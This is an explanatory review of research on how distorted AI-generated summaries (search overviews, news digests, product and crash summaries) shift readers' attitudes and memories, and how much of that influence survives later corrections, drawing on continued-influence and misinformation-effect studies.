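# Do readers keep believing distorted AI summaries after being told of the distortion?

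## What a distorted AI summary is and how lingering belief is measured

An AI summary is a short text in which a language model, a program trained on large amounts of writing to produce text, restates one or more sources. Examples include the overviews above search results, many phone news digests and some police incident reports. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) cite Google's figure of more than 2 billion users for its search overviews alone, and a field experiment in which those overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%. Many readers therefore see the summary without opening the source.

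Some of these summaries are wrong or slanted. A distortion here means any difference between summary and source that would mislead a reader. Readers who are later told of a distortion do not necessarily return to what they would have thought without it. Psychologists have studied this since the 1980s using ordinary news stories. They call it the continued influence effect, meaning that information still affects people's reasoning after it is corrected. Few experiments combine an AI summary with a correction, so much of the evidence comes from studies of other AI-generated text and of misinformation written by people.

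### A closed waterworks

A favourite story in that research concerns a waterworks. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, used a version in which a waterworks stops taking river water because of dead fish. A reporter blames a pharmaceutical company for dumping waste, and another reporter later states that there is no evidence against the company. The invented version below moves the error into an AI summary. First, the report in the local newspaper:

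> The town waterworks stopped taking water from the river on Monday after staff found dead fish at the intake. A biologist at the utility said a week of heat had left the river short of oxygen and killed the fish. A laboratory also found traces of solvent, too little to harm fish or people. Some residents blamed the paint factory upstream, which paid a fine in 2009. Inspectors checked the factory on Tuesday and found no leak.

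And the AI summary of it:

> The town waterworks has closed its river intake after a chemical leak killed fish. A laboratory found solvent in the water. Residents blame the paint factory upstream, which paid a fine in 2009.

The opening sentence contains a false statement, since nobody in the report found a leak and the biologist gave another cause. The sentence about solvent is true, but it leaves out the qualification about the level, a misleading omission that will make a reader mistake a trace for a poisoning. The last sentence is also accurate, apart from a quibble over the word "some", but the summary gives a third of its length to the case against the factory and doesn't mention the inspectors who found no leak. This is slant, one-sided selection or emphasis that favours a conclusion, even if every sentence is true. Slant overlaps with omission because it works partly by leaving things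 out, but here the omission misleads readers about a particular fact, the amount of solvent, while the slant misleads them about the balance of the evidence.

Real products make all three kinds of mistake. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, includes examples from chatbots answering questions about the news. Perplexity cited Czech Radio for the claim that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, which is actually in a legal grey area there. ChatGPT said that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. The researchers behind that number had enough information to investigate only 29 of the 219 events, and they found an effect in 25 of those. Because ChatGPT left this out, the share appeared to be 11% instead of 86%. When asked what China exports, Copilot drew on a radio debate between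 two opposing views but gave only one of them.

A summary can also omit the main event. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes an experiment in which Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno asked two consumer AI systems for neutral summaries of short animated clips of a car hitting a pedestrian. Of the 20 summaries, 19 left out the collision. Summaries probably lose hedges more often than main events. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) is fairly favorable to the products, but it reports that when summaries conveyed more fear than the article, it was usually because condensing had made a criticism or threat more direct and weakened the hedging around it. Work reviewed in *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) found that summaries of scientific studies also often lose the details that limit a finding's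 scope.

A summary can be distorted without anyone intending it, as when a model drops a condition while shortening a text. But people can also distort summaries on purpose. The company or office that runs the summariser could set it to favour a product, a political party or its own reputation. Outsiders have no access to the summariser and can only try to shape the material it draws on. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports a test of exposure to such material, in which NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard wrote queries based on false narratives spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the narratives, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

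A reader of the waterworks summary sees the same words whether the leak was accidental or deliberate, so there is no obvious reason for the belief itself to differ. Correction does differ, because manipulation can push many summaries in the same direction, while accidents may partly cancel out. And if the operator is responsible, the party best placed to send a correction has a reason not to.

### How often deployed summaries misstate their sources

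The largest recent count covers Google's AI Overviews. Between March 13 and April 21, 2026, Xu and colleagues sent Google 55,393 trending searches, and 7,583 of them returned an overview. A language model then broke the overviews into 98,020 single factual claims and checked each against the text of the pages the overview cited. The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims. For 7.0% of all claims, no cited page mentioned the matter. A cited page contradicted another 2.7%. One of these claims was that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, when the source described a flyby. For the remaining 1.4%, the cited pages gave conflicting information.

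Human annotators agreed with 98 of 100 of the model's verdicts, so the checking looks sound, but 11% may be best read as an upper limit. The team could not collect pages from social media and video sites. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather figures also changed after Google wrote the overview and before the crawler fetched the page, and an unsupported claim can still be true.

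In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) reported a much worse figure. They put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the cited statements they could check (95% confidence interval 45% to 69%). In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped its head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

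These results are hard to reconcile at first, because health was the best category in the earlier study, with 94.8% of claims supported. Differences in the questions explain some of the gap. Xu and colleagues had only 74 health overviews, all from trending searches. Agnoli and colleagues took their questions from a benchmark of realistic medical conversations. These questions averaged 44 words, and support fell as they became more complex. Their automatic checker was also stricter than human coders, and the figure was 47.1% before they corrected for this. It seems safer to conclude that AI Overviews have no single error rate than to choose one of the two studies' figures.

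Both counts start from the statements in a summary, so they cannot detect omissions. To measure omissions, Agnoli and colleagues had a model grade the overviews against physicians' lists of what a good answer to each question should and should not contain. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that the overviews lost, and stated errors for 11%. Where the physicians had listed specific inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid, 22.2% of the overviews made at least one. Because the overviews were compared with an ideal answer rather than with the cited pages, some of the missing content may have been missing from the sources too. An overview's accuracy was unrelated to how well its citations supported it.

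The start-up Oumi also tested both whether Google's AI overviews were accurate and whether their sources supported them. About nine in ten were accurate, but about half contained facts that their sources did not back up. The Decoder reported that Oumi ran the test for the *New York Times* on 4,326 searches, once before and once after an upgrade of Google's model. Accuracy improved after the upgrade, but the share of correct answers that a reader could not verify through the links rose from 37% to 56%. Google objected that the study has "serious holes".

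The EBU study is older but comes closest to counting the kinds of distortion separately. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in May and June 2025. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common (31%), followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). In 6% of the answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's content, the assistant had added a judgement or point of view that readers might attribute to the broadcaster. The models have changed a good deal since then and were already improving. The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between the BBC's own two rounds of testing.

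The 45% and 11% figures can't be compared directly, because the broadcasters counted whole answers and Xu and colleagues counted individual claims. An average overview has 13 claims, and 58% of the Google overviews they studied contained at least one unsupported claim.

Slant is the kind of distortion with the least data. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared the framing of interviews and product reviews with the framing of their summaries. Most of the models changed the framing in 14.5% to 16% of cases, and one small model changed it in 34.5%. All the models tested are now obsolete.

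### Warnings and corrections

An operator, publisher or experimenter can intervene at several points, and the terms for these interventions depend on when the message reaches the reader and how much it contains.

| Term | When it reaches the reader | Content | In the waterworks case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | Alongside every summary | A general notice that an AI can make mistakes | "AI summaries may contain errors." |
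| Specific warning | Usually before or during reading | A notice that this particular item is false, fabricated or biased | "This summary gives a false cause for the closure." |
| Prebunking, or inoculation | Before exposure | An explanation of how a source or a technique misleads | "Summaries of accidents can turn a suspicion into a cause. Check who said it." |
| Correction, or debunking | After exposure | What was wrong and, at best, what is true instead | "There was no leak. The fish died because heat had left the river short of oxygen." |
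| Retraction | After exposure | The withdrawal of a claim or a paper, with or without a replacement | "We withdraw the statement that a leak killed the fish." |

Google's standing notice, "AI responses may include mistakes", is a disclaimer that appears under good and bad overviews alike. A reader of an overview with 13 claims can't tell from the notice which ones to doubt. A specific warning is far more useful, but someone has to find the error first.

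When interpreting the experiments, it matters whether participants received a retraction, which only withdraws an explanation, or a correction, which also supplies a new one. Participants in the study by Hey and colleagues received a retraction. They learned that there was no evidence against the company and that its factory complied with all standards, but they did not learn what had killed the fish. The correction in the table gives the heat as a replacement explanation.

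### The three-group experiment

To measure how much of a distortion survives correction, researchers need to randomly assign people to three groups. Group B, the baseline, never sees the distortion. Group U sees it without a correction, and group C sees it and then gets the correction. In the waterworks case, group B would read an accurate summary, group U the distorted one, and group C the distorted one followed by the note about the heat. Everyone then rates a statement such as "The paint factory should pay for the damage" from 1 (strong disagreement) to 7 (strong agreement).

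With B, U and C standing for the groups' average ratings, the retained share is

R = (C − B) / (U − B)

The denominator is the effect of the distortion when nobody corrects it, and the numerator is the effect that remains after the correction. Suppose the averages are B = 3, U = 5 and C = 4. The distortion raised agreement by two points, one point remained after the correction, and R = (4 − 3) / (5 − 3) = 50%. An R of zero means that the correction brought people back to the baseline, and an R of 100% means that it had no effect. A negative R means that the correction overshot, leaving people with a more favorable view of the factory than if they had never read about a leak.

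Without group B, we would know that the correction lowered agreement from 5 to 4, but not whether the distortion still had any influence. No influence would remain if people who never heard of a leak would have answered 4, but two thirds of the effect would remain if they would have answered 2. The bottom of the scale can't serve as the baseline, because some readers of an accurate report will also want the factory to pay after learning about the residents and the old fine.

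Many good studies lack one of the groups because they ask a different question. All 435 participants in the main experiment by Hey and colleagues read both the accusation and the retraction. The researchers could show that agreement with the accusation dropped after the retraction, and that the credibility of the two reporters affected how much agreement remained. They could not show how much higher the remaining agreement was than among people who had never read the accusation. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) compared people who saw an AI summary on a mock search page with people who saw none, 2,004 participants in all, but nobody received a correction. Its control group also differs from the ideal group B, because the comparison combines the effect of seeing any summary with the effect of the summary's stance.

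R becomes unstable when the distortion had little effect on readers. With B = 3, U = 3.2 and C = 3.1, R is again 50%, but a change of a tenth of a point in C, well within the noise of an ordinary survey, makes it 100% or zero. Because R is calculated from averages, 50% can mean either that every reader kept half of the effect or that half of the readers kept all of it. R also applies only to the time of testing. Hey and colleagues waited 45 minutes before asking their final questions, which is longer than in an immediate test but much shorter than the time people hold opinions about a factory.

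### Four outcomes

The retained share also depends on which question researchers ask. They can ask about belief in the claim itself, such as whether a chemical leak killed the fish. They can ask for a judgement that someone would infer from the claim, such as whether the factory should pay, without mentioning the leak. They can measure an attitude, such as how favourably people feel towards the factory. Or they can test memory for the source by asking whether the claim about the leak came from the newspaper, the AI summary or the correction.

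A correction may change some of a reader's responses and not others. One reader may accept that there was no leak and still want the factory to pay. Another may remember the correction almost word for word and still dislike the company. A third may recall the leak but forget that it came from a summary that turned out to be wrong. In principle, R could be 10% for belief and 80% for attitude in the same experiment, and a headline that the correction "worked" would be true for belief but badly misleading about attitude.

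Researchers do not always keep these apart. Hey and colleagues used one statement that repeated the accusation and five that followed from it, such as that the company should take responsibility, and averaged all six into a single score. They tested memory separately, with eight statements about details like the number of households the waterworks supplies, so they measured memory for the content, not for its source. Xu, Dash and colleagues, by contrast, reported each outcome separately. A summary at the top of the page shifted attitudes more than the same summary in the middle, but its position made no reliable difference to what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

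Asking people directly whether a summary influenced them is a poor substitute for any of these measures. In *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries shown with user reviews, the summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked it that way. Many participants had described themselves as sceptical of the summary.

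## What a distorted summary does to opinions, choices and memory

A correction can only remove an effect that a summary has already had. Researchers have measured that effect directly with AI summaries, so this section has less need to draw on studies of other misinformation. Their results range from a modest change in attitude to a large change in memory for a single detail. Much of the variation comes from what people read alongside the summary and what the researchers asked them afterwards.

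### Two summaries of the same search results

The largest experiment, by Xu, Dash and colleagues, comes close to testing the effect of slant alone. They prepared 12 mock search results on each of four topics: raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners and genetically modified food. For each topic, four results described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. OpenAI's GPT-4o then summarised each set twice, in about 100 words, with instructions to highlight only the benefits in one summary and only the harms in the other. In April 2025, 2,004 American adults each saw the 12 results for one topic. About 1,600 of them also saw one of the summaries, at the top or in the middle of the page.

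The summaries added no information to the page. One raw-milk summary listed help with digestion, fewer allergies, a stronger immune system and better nutrition, while the other listed dangerous bacteria, kidney failure, paralysis and bird flu. Both came from the same 12 results, so anyone who read down the page would have found the points their summary left out.

Participants then gave ratings on scales from 1 to 6. The table shows the average ratings, with the effect size d in brackets. To calculate d, the difference between a group's average rating and that of the group without a summary is divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread.

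| Rating | No summary | Benefits only | Harms only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 3.43 | 3.81 (d = 0.25) | 3.05 (d = −0.27) |
| Intention to consume or use | 3.45 | 3.59 (d = 0.09) | 3.10 (d = −0.21) |
| Policy support | 2.18 | 2.25 (d = 0.04) | 1.84 (d = −0.23) |

The summaries moved attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation in each direction. Someone in the middle of the group without a summary would move to roughly its 60th percentile after reading about benefits, or its 40th after reading about harms. Psychologists would call this a small effect, but participants spent only about a minute and a half on the page, and the two groups of summary readers ended up 0.76 points apart.

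The paper concludes that the summaries also changed intentions and policy support, which is only partly right. Its main test considered the two kinds of summary together. When each kind was tested separately, only the harm summaries produced a reliable difference from the control group on these outcomes, and chance could explain the small differences after the benefit summaries. The team found no reliable difference when it compared the sizes of the two effects directly, so the results don't show that bad news persuades people more than good news.

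The policy question was about support for restrictions, such as limits on the sale of raw milk, yet scores fell when people read about harms. The team probably reversed the scale, so a low score means strong support for restrictions.

Summaries in the middle of the page still shifted attitudes, which averaged 3.74 after people read about benefits and 3.17 after they read about harms.

All these averages include people who ignored the summary. Of the 1,608 participants who had one on their page, 1,214 reported that they noticed and read it. If the summary had no effect on the others, its effect on those who read it was about a third larger than the table shows. This estimate is rough because the AI label was in small print, and some people may have read the summary without realising it was AI-generated.

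Trust in AI and familiarity with the topic mattered mainly for the benefit summaries. The effect of these summaries on attitudes was a quarter of a point larger for each extra point of trust on a six-point scale, and about a fifth of a point smaller for each extra point of familiarity. The harm summaries shifted attitudes by a similar amount regardless of trust or familiarity, so distrust of AI offered little protection against them. These findings are more tentative than the main ones because the team ran two dozen tests of this kind and asked about familiarity only after people had seen the page.

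At the end, after collecting the ratings, the researchers debriefed participants who had seen false statements, which amounts to a correction. A follow-up that measured how much of the shift in attitudes remained after the debriefing would need many more people. With 400 in each group, the difference between two groups' average attitudes has a margin of error of about 0.2 points, roughly half the shift that the benefit summaries caused.

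### When the summary replaces the source

A much smaller study found a much larger figure for purchases. According to ScienceBlog's *Chatbots are rewriting what you think about the products you buy*, computer scientists at the University of California, San Diego compared 70 participants' reactions to product reviews and to a language model's summaries of them. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that people who read a positive summary said they would buy the product 83.7% of the time, compared with 52.3% for those who read the original reviews.

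A sample of 70 people is enough to make the direction of the 32-point gap fairly believable, but not its size. If half of them had read each version and each had made a single decision, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 11 to 52 points. Participants also only said whether they would buy something, and didn't have to pay for it.

The effect may be larger partly because the summary replaced the review. In ScienceBlog's example, a chatbot described a headlamp as bright, versatile and perfect for camping. It left out the stiff headband, the fiddly charging port and the two stars that the reviewer had taken off. Someone who read only this summary would not learn about these drawbacks, whereas everyone in the search experiment had the opposing results in front of them. Both situations are plausible, but people who read an AI overview without clicking on anything are more like those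 who see only the headlamp summary.

The shopping study still doesn't isolate the effect of distortion. A short, tidy summary may make a product more appealing than a rambling review does, even if the summary includes the review's complaints. To isolate that effect, the study would need a group that read an accurate summary of the same review, like group B in the waterworks example.

### Influence that readers do not notice

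*First Impressions* covers people who read a summary and its source one after the other. The experiment used four Amazon products: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags. All 278 participants read the seller's description first. Some then read an AI summary followed by four customer reviews, and others read the reviews before the summary. After each step, they rated the product and how likely they were to buy it for a friend, both on five-point scales.

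The researchers created positive and negative versions of Amazon's real summaries by reversing the judgements by hand. For example, the camera's autofocus was fast in one version and slow in the other. The reviews were also either positive or negative, so they sometimes agreed with the summary and sometimes contradicted it.

Summaries had more influence when people read them before the reviews. By the paper's regression estimates, a negative summary lowered attitudes by about 1.5 points if people read it first and by 0.6 if they had already read the reviews. A positive summary raised them by only 0.3 and 0.2 points. Negative summaries may have had more effect because a seller's description gives most people a fairly good opinion of a product, which leaves more room to lower it than to raise it. The rewritten summaries were more one-sided than Amazon's usually are, so a typical Amazon summary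 would probably have less effect.

The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second. When the summary and reviews disagreed, 46% of attitude ratings stayed the same after people read the summary, but only 23% after they read the reviews. This is encouraging for people who go on to read the source, because reviews that contradict a summary work somewhat like a correction. However, the main analysis measures how much each text changed people's attitudes, so it doesn't establish whether those who read a misleading summary first ended up with the attitudes they would have formed from the reviews alone.

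Participants also ranked the description, the summary and the reviews by helpfulness. They ranked the summary above the reviews in 15.6% of cases, and one participant wrote, "I listen to people over AI." Yet the summary had changed their ratings more than the reviews had in about 27% to 28% of cases.

The ratio is questionable. The paper reports that the summary had more influence in about 28% of all cases, and that people wrongly credited the reviews in about 28% of all cases. Both figures can be right only if nobody correctly credited the summary, which is hard to reconcile with the other results. The researchers also did not preregister this analysis.

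Some of the mismatch could also have a more innocent explanation. Suppose someone reads a positive summary, raises their rating, and then reads four positive reviews with far more detail. The reviews don't change the rating, because the summary has already raised it, but the person might still sensibly call them more helpful. The analysis would count that as a failure to notice the summary's influence.

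Even so, summaries probably have some influence that readers don't notice, which would make a later warning less effective. Someone might read the distorted waterworks summary, then the newspaper report, and blame the paint factory. If they think the report convinced them, a notice that the summary was faulty gives them no reason to reconsider. Some readers may not realize that the notice is about something they read. In the search experiment, 387 of the 2,004 participants answered incorrectly when asked whether their page had contained an AI summary.

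Making people more suspicious of AI in general would not necessarily help either. Most participants in *First Impressions* already preferred the reviews. The paper suggests that designers should instead help people see when a summary has changed their judgement. For example, a shop could show customers how their rating changed after each text, though the study did not test this.

### Memory of a car crash

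Some AI summaries cover events that the reader witnessed, such as a meeting at work or, for a police officer, an arrest. A distorted summary can interfere with the reader's own memory of the event. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect, in which misleading information received after an event changes a person's memory of it. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and Dianat, 2025) notes that the effect is well known enough to have its own Wikipedia entry.

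SmarterArticles describes classic experiments from 1974 in which Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed people films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going. People gave higher speeds when the question used "smashed" rather than a milder verb such as "hit". A week later, those who had heard "smashed" were more likely to remember broken glass, although the films showed none.

Four years later, Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns reported experiments with 1,242 participants, who watched slides of a car hitting a pedestrian. Some then received misleading information that described a stop sign as a yield sign, or the reverse. They were worse at recognising what they had seen when tested later. The misleading information reduced accuracy more when it came just before the test than when it came immediately after the slides.

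Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, updated this design for AI summaries. Participants watched a 25-second animation in which a red car approaches a junction, turns and hits a pedestrian. The junction had a stop sign in one version and a yield sign in the other. Between 24 and 48 hours later, participants read a summary of the clip and answered 12 questions, each with two possible answers. The researchers had edited AI-generated text so that some participants read about the wrong sign.

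Of those who read an accurate summary, 83.6% chose the correct sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one. They still remembered the clip in general, since 96.6% of answers about whether it was day or night were correct. Reports of the sample size differ slightly. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) gives 331, which SmarterArticles explains is the number who completed both sessions. After attention checks, 328 remained.

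The 39-point gap may reflect help from the accurate summary as well as harm from the misleading one, because people who were unsure could take the right answer from one as easily as the wrong answer from the other. It therefore does not mean that the misleading summary erased the sign from 39% of memories. On a simple reading, 39% of participants went along with whatever they had just read. If all of them would otherwise have remembered the sign, accuracy without any summary would have been 84%, and the misleading summary caused the whole gap. If none of them would have remembered it and all had guessed, half would have been right, and accuracy would have been about 64%. In that case, the misleading summary lowered accuracy by about 19 points and the accurate one raised it by about the same amount.

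Only a group that read no summary could show where the true effect falls between these extremes. The comparison with accurate summaries is still right for calculating a retained share, but it gives a poor estimate of how much the misleading text damaged unaided memory.

The researchers told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a person had, and Neuroscience News reports no difference in how often the two groups accepted the error. People's trust in AI and familiarity with it made no difference either. But if the groups were equal in size, only about 80 people read each version of the misleading summary. The study could then reliably detect only a change in accuracy of roughly 15 points or more, so the label may have had a smaller benefit. A label that names the writer also doesn't warn readers that the text contains an error. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated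 misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) also tested safeguards, using an AI-written police report.

The result is a problem for organisations that expect a human reviewer to catch the AI's mistakes. A police officer may check a draft report against memory after the draft has already changed that memory. Watching the video again would avoid this, but it would use up some of the time the summary saved.

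### The errors in the generated summaries

The same paper includes an audit of unedited AI summaries of the crash. The team gave the two clips to ChatGPT-5.5 and to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, an older and lighter model from Google, and asked each model for five summaries per clip. The instructions were to write at least 300 words of neutral description, without speculation or invented facts.

Apart from the missing collisions, each of the 20 summaries contained between 7 and 21 other mistakes. On average, they left out 51.6% of the central details. The researchers classed inaccuracies in 13 summaries as critical, and 12 summaries added things that were not in the clip, including extra vehicles and pedestrians. In one summary, the pedestrian stayed out of the road.

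These results are very poor, but they come from one prompt and two very similar clips. They also only partly match the memory experiment, because the audit mainly found omissions, while the experiment tested a substituted detail. SmarterArticles describes errors of exactly this kind as routine, which is fair for inaccuracies in general but doesn't account for that difference.

A summary that leaves out the collision might do less damage to memory, because it offers no false detail to replace the true one. But it might also make the collision seem less important, or lead witnesses to leave it out of their own accounts. We can't tell from the experiment, because its participants read a plausible account with one error that the researchers had chosen. A reader who saw a pedestrian get hit might have less trust in an account that omits the collision.

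### Why another experiment found a smaller effect

Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues had earlier tested misleading summaries and got much weaker results. Their 180 participants, in five groups of 36, each read one of three articles. One group then received nothing further, one read an honest summary, one read a misleading summary, and the other two discussed the article with either an honest or a misleading chatbot.

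The misleading summary increased false memories only slightly, and the increase was not statistically significant. The chatbot, which slipped small pieces of misinformation into the conversation, both created more false memories and reduced correct ones, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*. MIT Media Lab, where the researchers worked, says the rate of false recollection was significantly higher than with misinformation in ordinary text. Flam, in *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it*, adds that misleading summaries and chats left people with less true information and less confidence in it. The summary may therefore have done some harm that the count of false memories did not measure.

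Sample size explains why a small effect would fail to reach significance. With 36 people in a group, researchers have a good chance of detecting only effects of about two thirds of a standard deviation or more. Xu, Dash and colleagues planned for 400 per group so that they could detect an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation. But small groups do not explain why the effect was small. If the test had been a single question about a road sign, and accuracy had fallen from 84% to 45%, researchers would have detected the drop with groups of 36 more than nine times out of ten.

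Delay is a more plausible explanation. Sim and colleagues waited at least a day after the clip before showing people the summary, then tested them right after they read it. Their memory of the clip had time to fade, while the misleading text was still fresh. Participants in the chatbot experiment apparently did everything in one sitting, when they could still remember the article well enough to resist a summary that contradicted it. This explanation also fits the 1978 finding that misleading information does more damage when it comes just before a test.

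The material also differed. A road sign in a 25-second clip is easy to miss, especially when a car then hits someone. Viewers had no reason to think the sign would matter, and stop and yield signs are equally plausible at a junction. Someone who has read an article has at least seen its main facts in words, the same form as the summary. The test questions probably mattered too, because Sim and colleagues asked about one detail that psychologists had already shown to be vulnerable. A broader set of questions would include facts that people remember well.

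Interaction may explain the difference between summary and chatbot within the earlier study, where the articles and the test were the same. It can't explain the difference between the two studies, because participants in both only read the misleading summaries. People in a conversation ask questions and respond to the answers, so they probably think more about a false detail than they would if they only read it. A chatbot can also repeat the detail. Xu, Dash and colleagues cite work on another form of interaction, in which biased autocomplete suggestions shifted the attitudes of people who were writing.

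An experiment that varied the delay and the type of detail separately would help to settle this. Until then, it seems sensible to treat the 39-point gap as the effect a misleading summary can have on a detail that people barely noticed and have had a day to forget. It would be a mistake to expect the same effect on the main facts of an article someone has just read. Most readers of a search overview are in neither position, because they never saw the source and so have no memory of it.

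### When AI summaries help people remember

Accurate AI summaries can help people remember facts. *Generating the Past* (2025) reports two experiments on learning about historical events, which compared ChatGPT's summaries with human-written blog posts and Wikipedia articles. Readers of the AI summaries recalled more of the facts.

The second experiment also included summaries with an AI label and summaries with a political slant. Factual recall is useful for testing whether a label puts readers off learning, but it can miss most of the harm from slant. In the waterworks case, a reader who remembers the 2009 fine has learned something true, but is also more likely to blame the paint factory because of it.

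A distorted summary may be more harmful if readers remember it well. If a clear, compact text helps people remember accurate facts, it presumably helps them remember false or selectively chosen ones too. None of these experiments tested that directly.

Other research has found that people learn less from AI summaries than from searching for themselves. Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources* describes seven experiments by researchers from Wharton and New Mexico State, with more than 10,000 participants. Some participants used a chatbot to learn about subjects such as gardening, health and scams, and others used ordinary web search. The chatbot users learned faster but gained shallower knowledge. When they gave advice afterwards, it contained fewer concrete facts and varied less from person to person. Other people who rated this advice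 found it less informative and were less inclined to trust it.

The two sets of results are compatible. Participants in the history experiments read a text that someone had chosen for them, and a clear summary made its facts easier to remember. People who search for themselves must compare several pages and decide what matters, which takes longer but apparently leaves them knowing more. How much they know also affects how vulnerable they are to the next distorted summary. The benefit summaries in the search experiment most affected people who knew little about the topic, and someone who has learned about it only from short digests has fewer facts to check a summary against.

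## Why corrected information keeps influencing people

Psychologists still disagree about what causes the continued influence effect. The experiments below show how people deal with corrected claims in general. Psychologists, not an AI, wrote the stories, accusations and corrections, so applying the results to AI summaries requires some guesswork.

### The warehouse fire

The classic experiment concerns a fire in a stationery warehouse. Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, adapted the story from a 1988 study by Wilkes and Leatherbarrow. Participants read 13 short messages about the investigation. The fourth suggested that a short circuit in a closet had started the fire, and the fifth reported that the closet had contained cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. The next few mentioned oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes, all of which the paint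 and gas would explain. In the eleventh, a police investigator said that the closet had been empty.

Participants wrote down what they remembered and spent ten minutes on another task. They then answered ten questions about facts in the messages and ten that required inferences, such as what could have caused the explosions. That question doesn't mention paint or gas, so anyone who answers "the gas cylinders" has brought up the retracted claim unprompted. This influence may not show up in answers to direct questions. When the researchers asked directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13% of participants named the paint and gas.

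The 61 students were in three groups. One received the correction, one did not, and the third received a version in which the closet was empty from the start and the paint and gas were in a shop across the street whose manager had raised the alarm. On average, the uncorrected group made 3.88 inferences that fitted the paint and gas story, the corrected group 3.40 and the shop group 1.13. If the shop group is the baseline, the share of the story's influence that remained after the correction is (3.40 − 1.13) / (3.88 − 1.13), or about 83%. This figure is rough because each group had only about 20 people.

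In the corrected group, 80% recalled the correction, so inattention doesn't explain why the corrected information kept influencing them. Most of the shop group remembered that the shop sold paint and gas but seldom used this to explain the fire, so a mere mention in the story doesn't explain it either. The shop group had also read about the oily smoke and explosions, which helps to rule out the possibility that people were reasonably inferring something flammable from those clues, whatever the closet contained.

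In a second experiment, with 81 students, some corrections included a new cause for the fire. Firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags and emptied steel drums, which suggested arson.

| What participants read | Inferences about paint and gas | Direct mentions of paint and gas |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, no correction | 4.32 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty" | 4.14 | 3.71 |
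| Paint and gas, then "the closet was empty" and signs of arson | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Signs of arson only | 2.10 | 0.29 |

With the arson-only group as the baseline, the retained share of the inferences was 92% after the bare retraction and 23% when people also learned of the arson. The 92% is less certain because people who received the bare retraction had no evidence of arson to suggest other answers. Learning of a new cause clearly reduced the inferences, but the retained share of mentions of the paint and gas was still 93%. Some of those mentions may reflect memory for the story, since the count included what participants wrote when they recalled it.

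### How much remains on average

Several teams have pooled such experiments in meta-analyses, which average the results of many studies. *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) combined 52 sets of results from 6,878 participants and reported three effects, which match the comparisons between groups B, U and C.

| Effect | Comparison | Size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Uncorrected readers and people who never saw the claim (U and B) | 2.41 to 3.08 |
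| Debunking | Uncorrected and corrected readers (U and C) | 1.14 to 1.33 |
| Persistence | Corrected readers and people who never saw the claim (C and B) | 0.75 to 1.06 |

These are huge effects. The one-sided search summaries shifted attitudes by only about 0.25. In a single experiment, the debunking and persistence effects would add up to the misinformation effect. Here, even the upper ends of their ranges add up to only 2.39, which is less than the misinformation effect, probably because different experiments contributed to each figure. The share of the misinformation effect that remains after debunking is therefore uncertain. It is 33% if we divide the midpoint of the persistence range by that of the misinformation range, but 55% if we instead estimate persistence by subtracting the debunking effect from the misinformation effect.

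Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, also estimated how much influence misinformation keeps after a correction, and found far less. Across 32 studies with 6,527 participants, the remaining effect was a correlation of −0.05, equivalent to about a tenth of a standard deviation, and only just statistically significant (p = .045). Corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview and came from whoever had spread the misinformation. They worked less well when the misinformation had a credible source, when people had seen it several times, or when the correction was delayed.

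The gap between these two meta-analyses is too wide to be chance. One likely reason is that they pooled different kinds of claims. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, found that corrections had a much larger effect on misinformation invented by researchers (r = .48) than on real-world misinformation (r = .14). These correlations correspond to a d of roughly 1.1 and 0.3, so the debunking effects in the 2017 meta-analysis are about what one would expect for invented stories. However, a weak correction effect doesn't imply a large retained share. If people have already heard a claim many times, hearing it again in an experiment may barely change their minds, which leaves little for the correction to undo.

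AI summaries could resemble either case. Someone who first learns of the closed waterworks from a summary is in much the same position as someone reading an invented story, but someone reading a summary about vaccines probably already has opinions about them.

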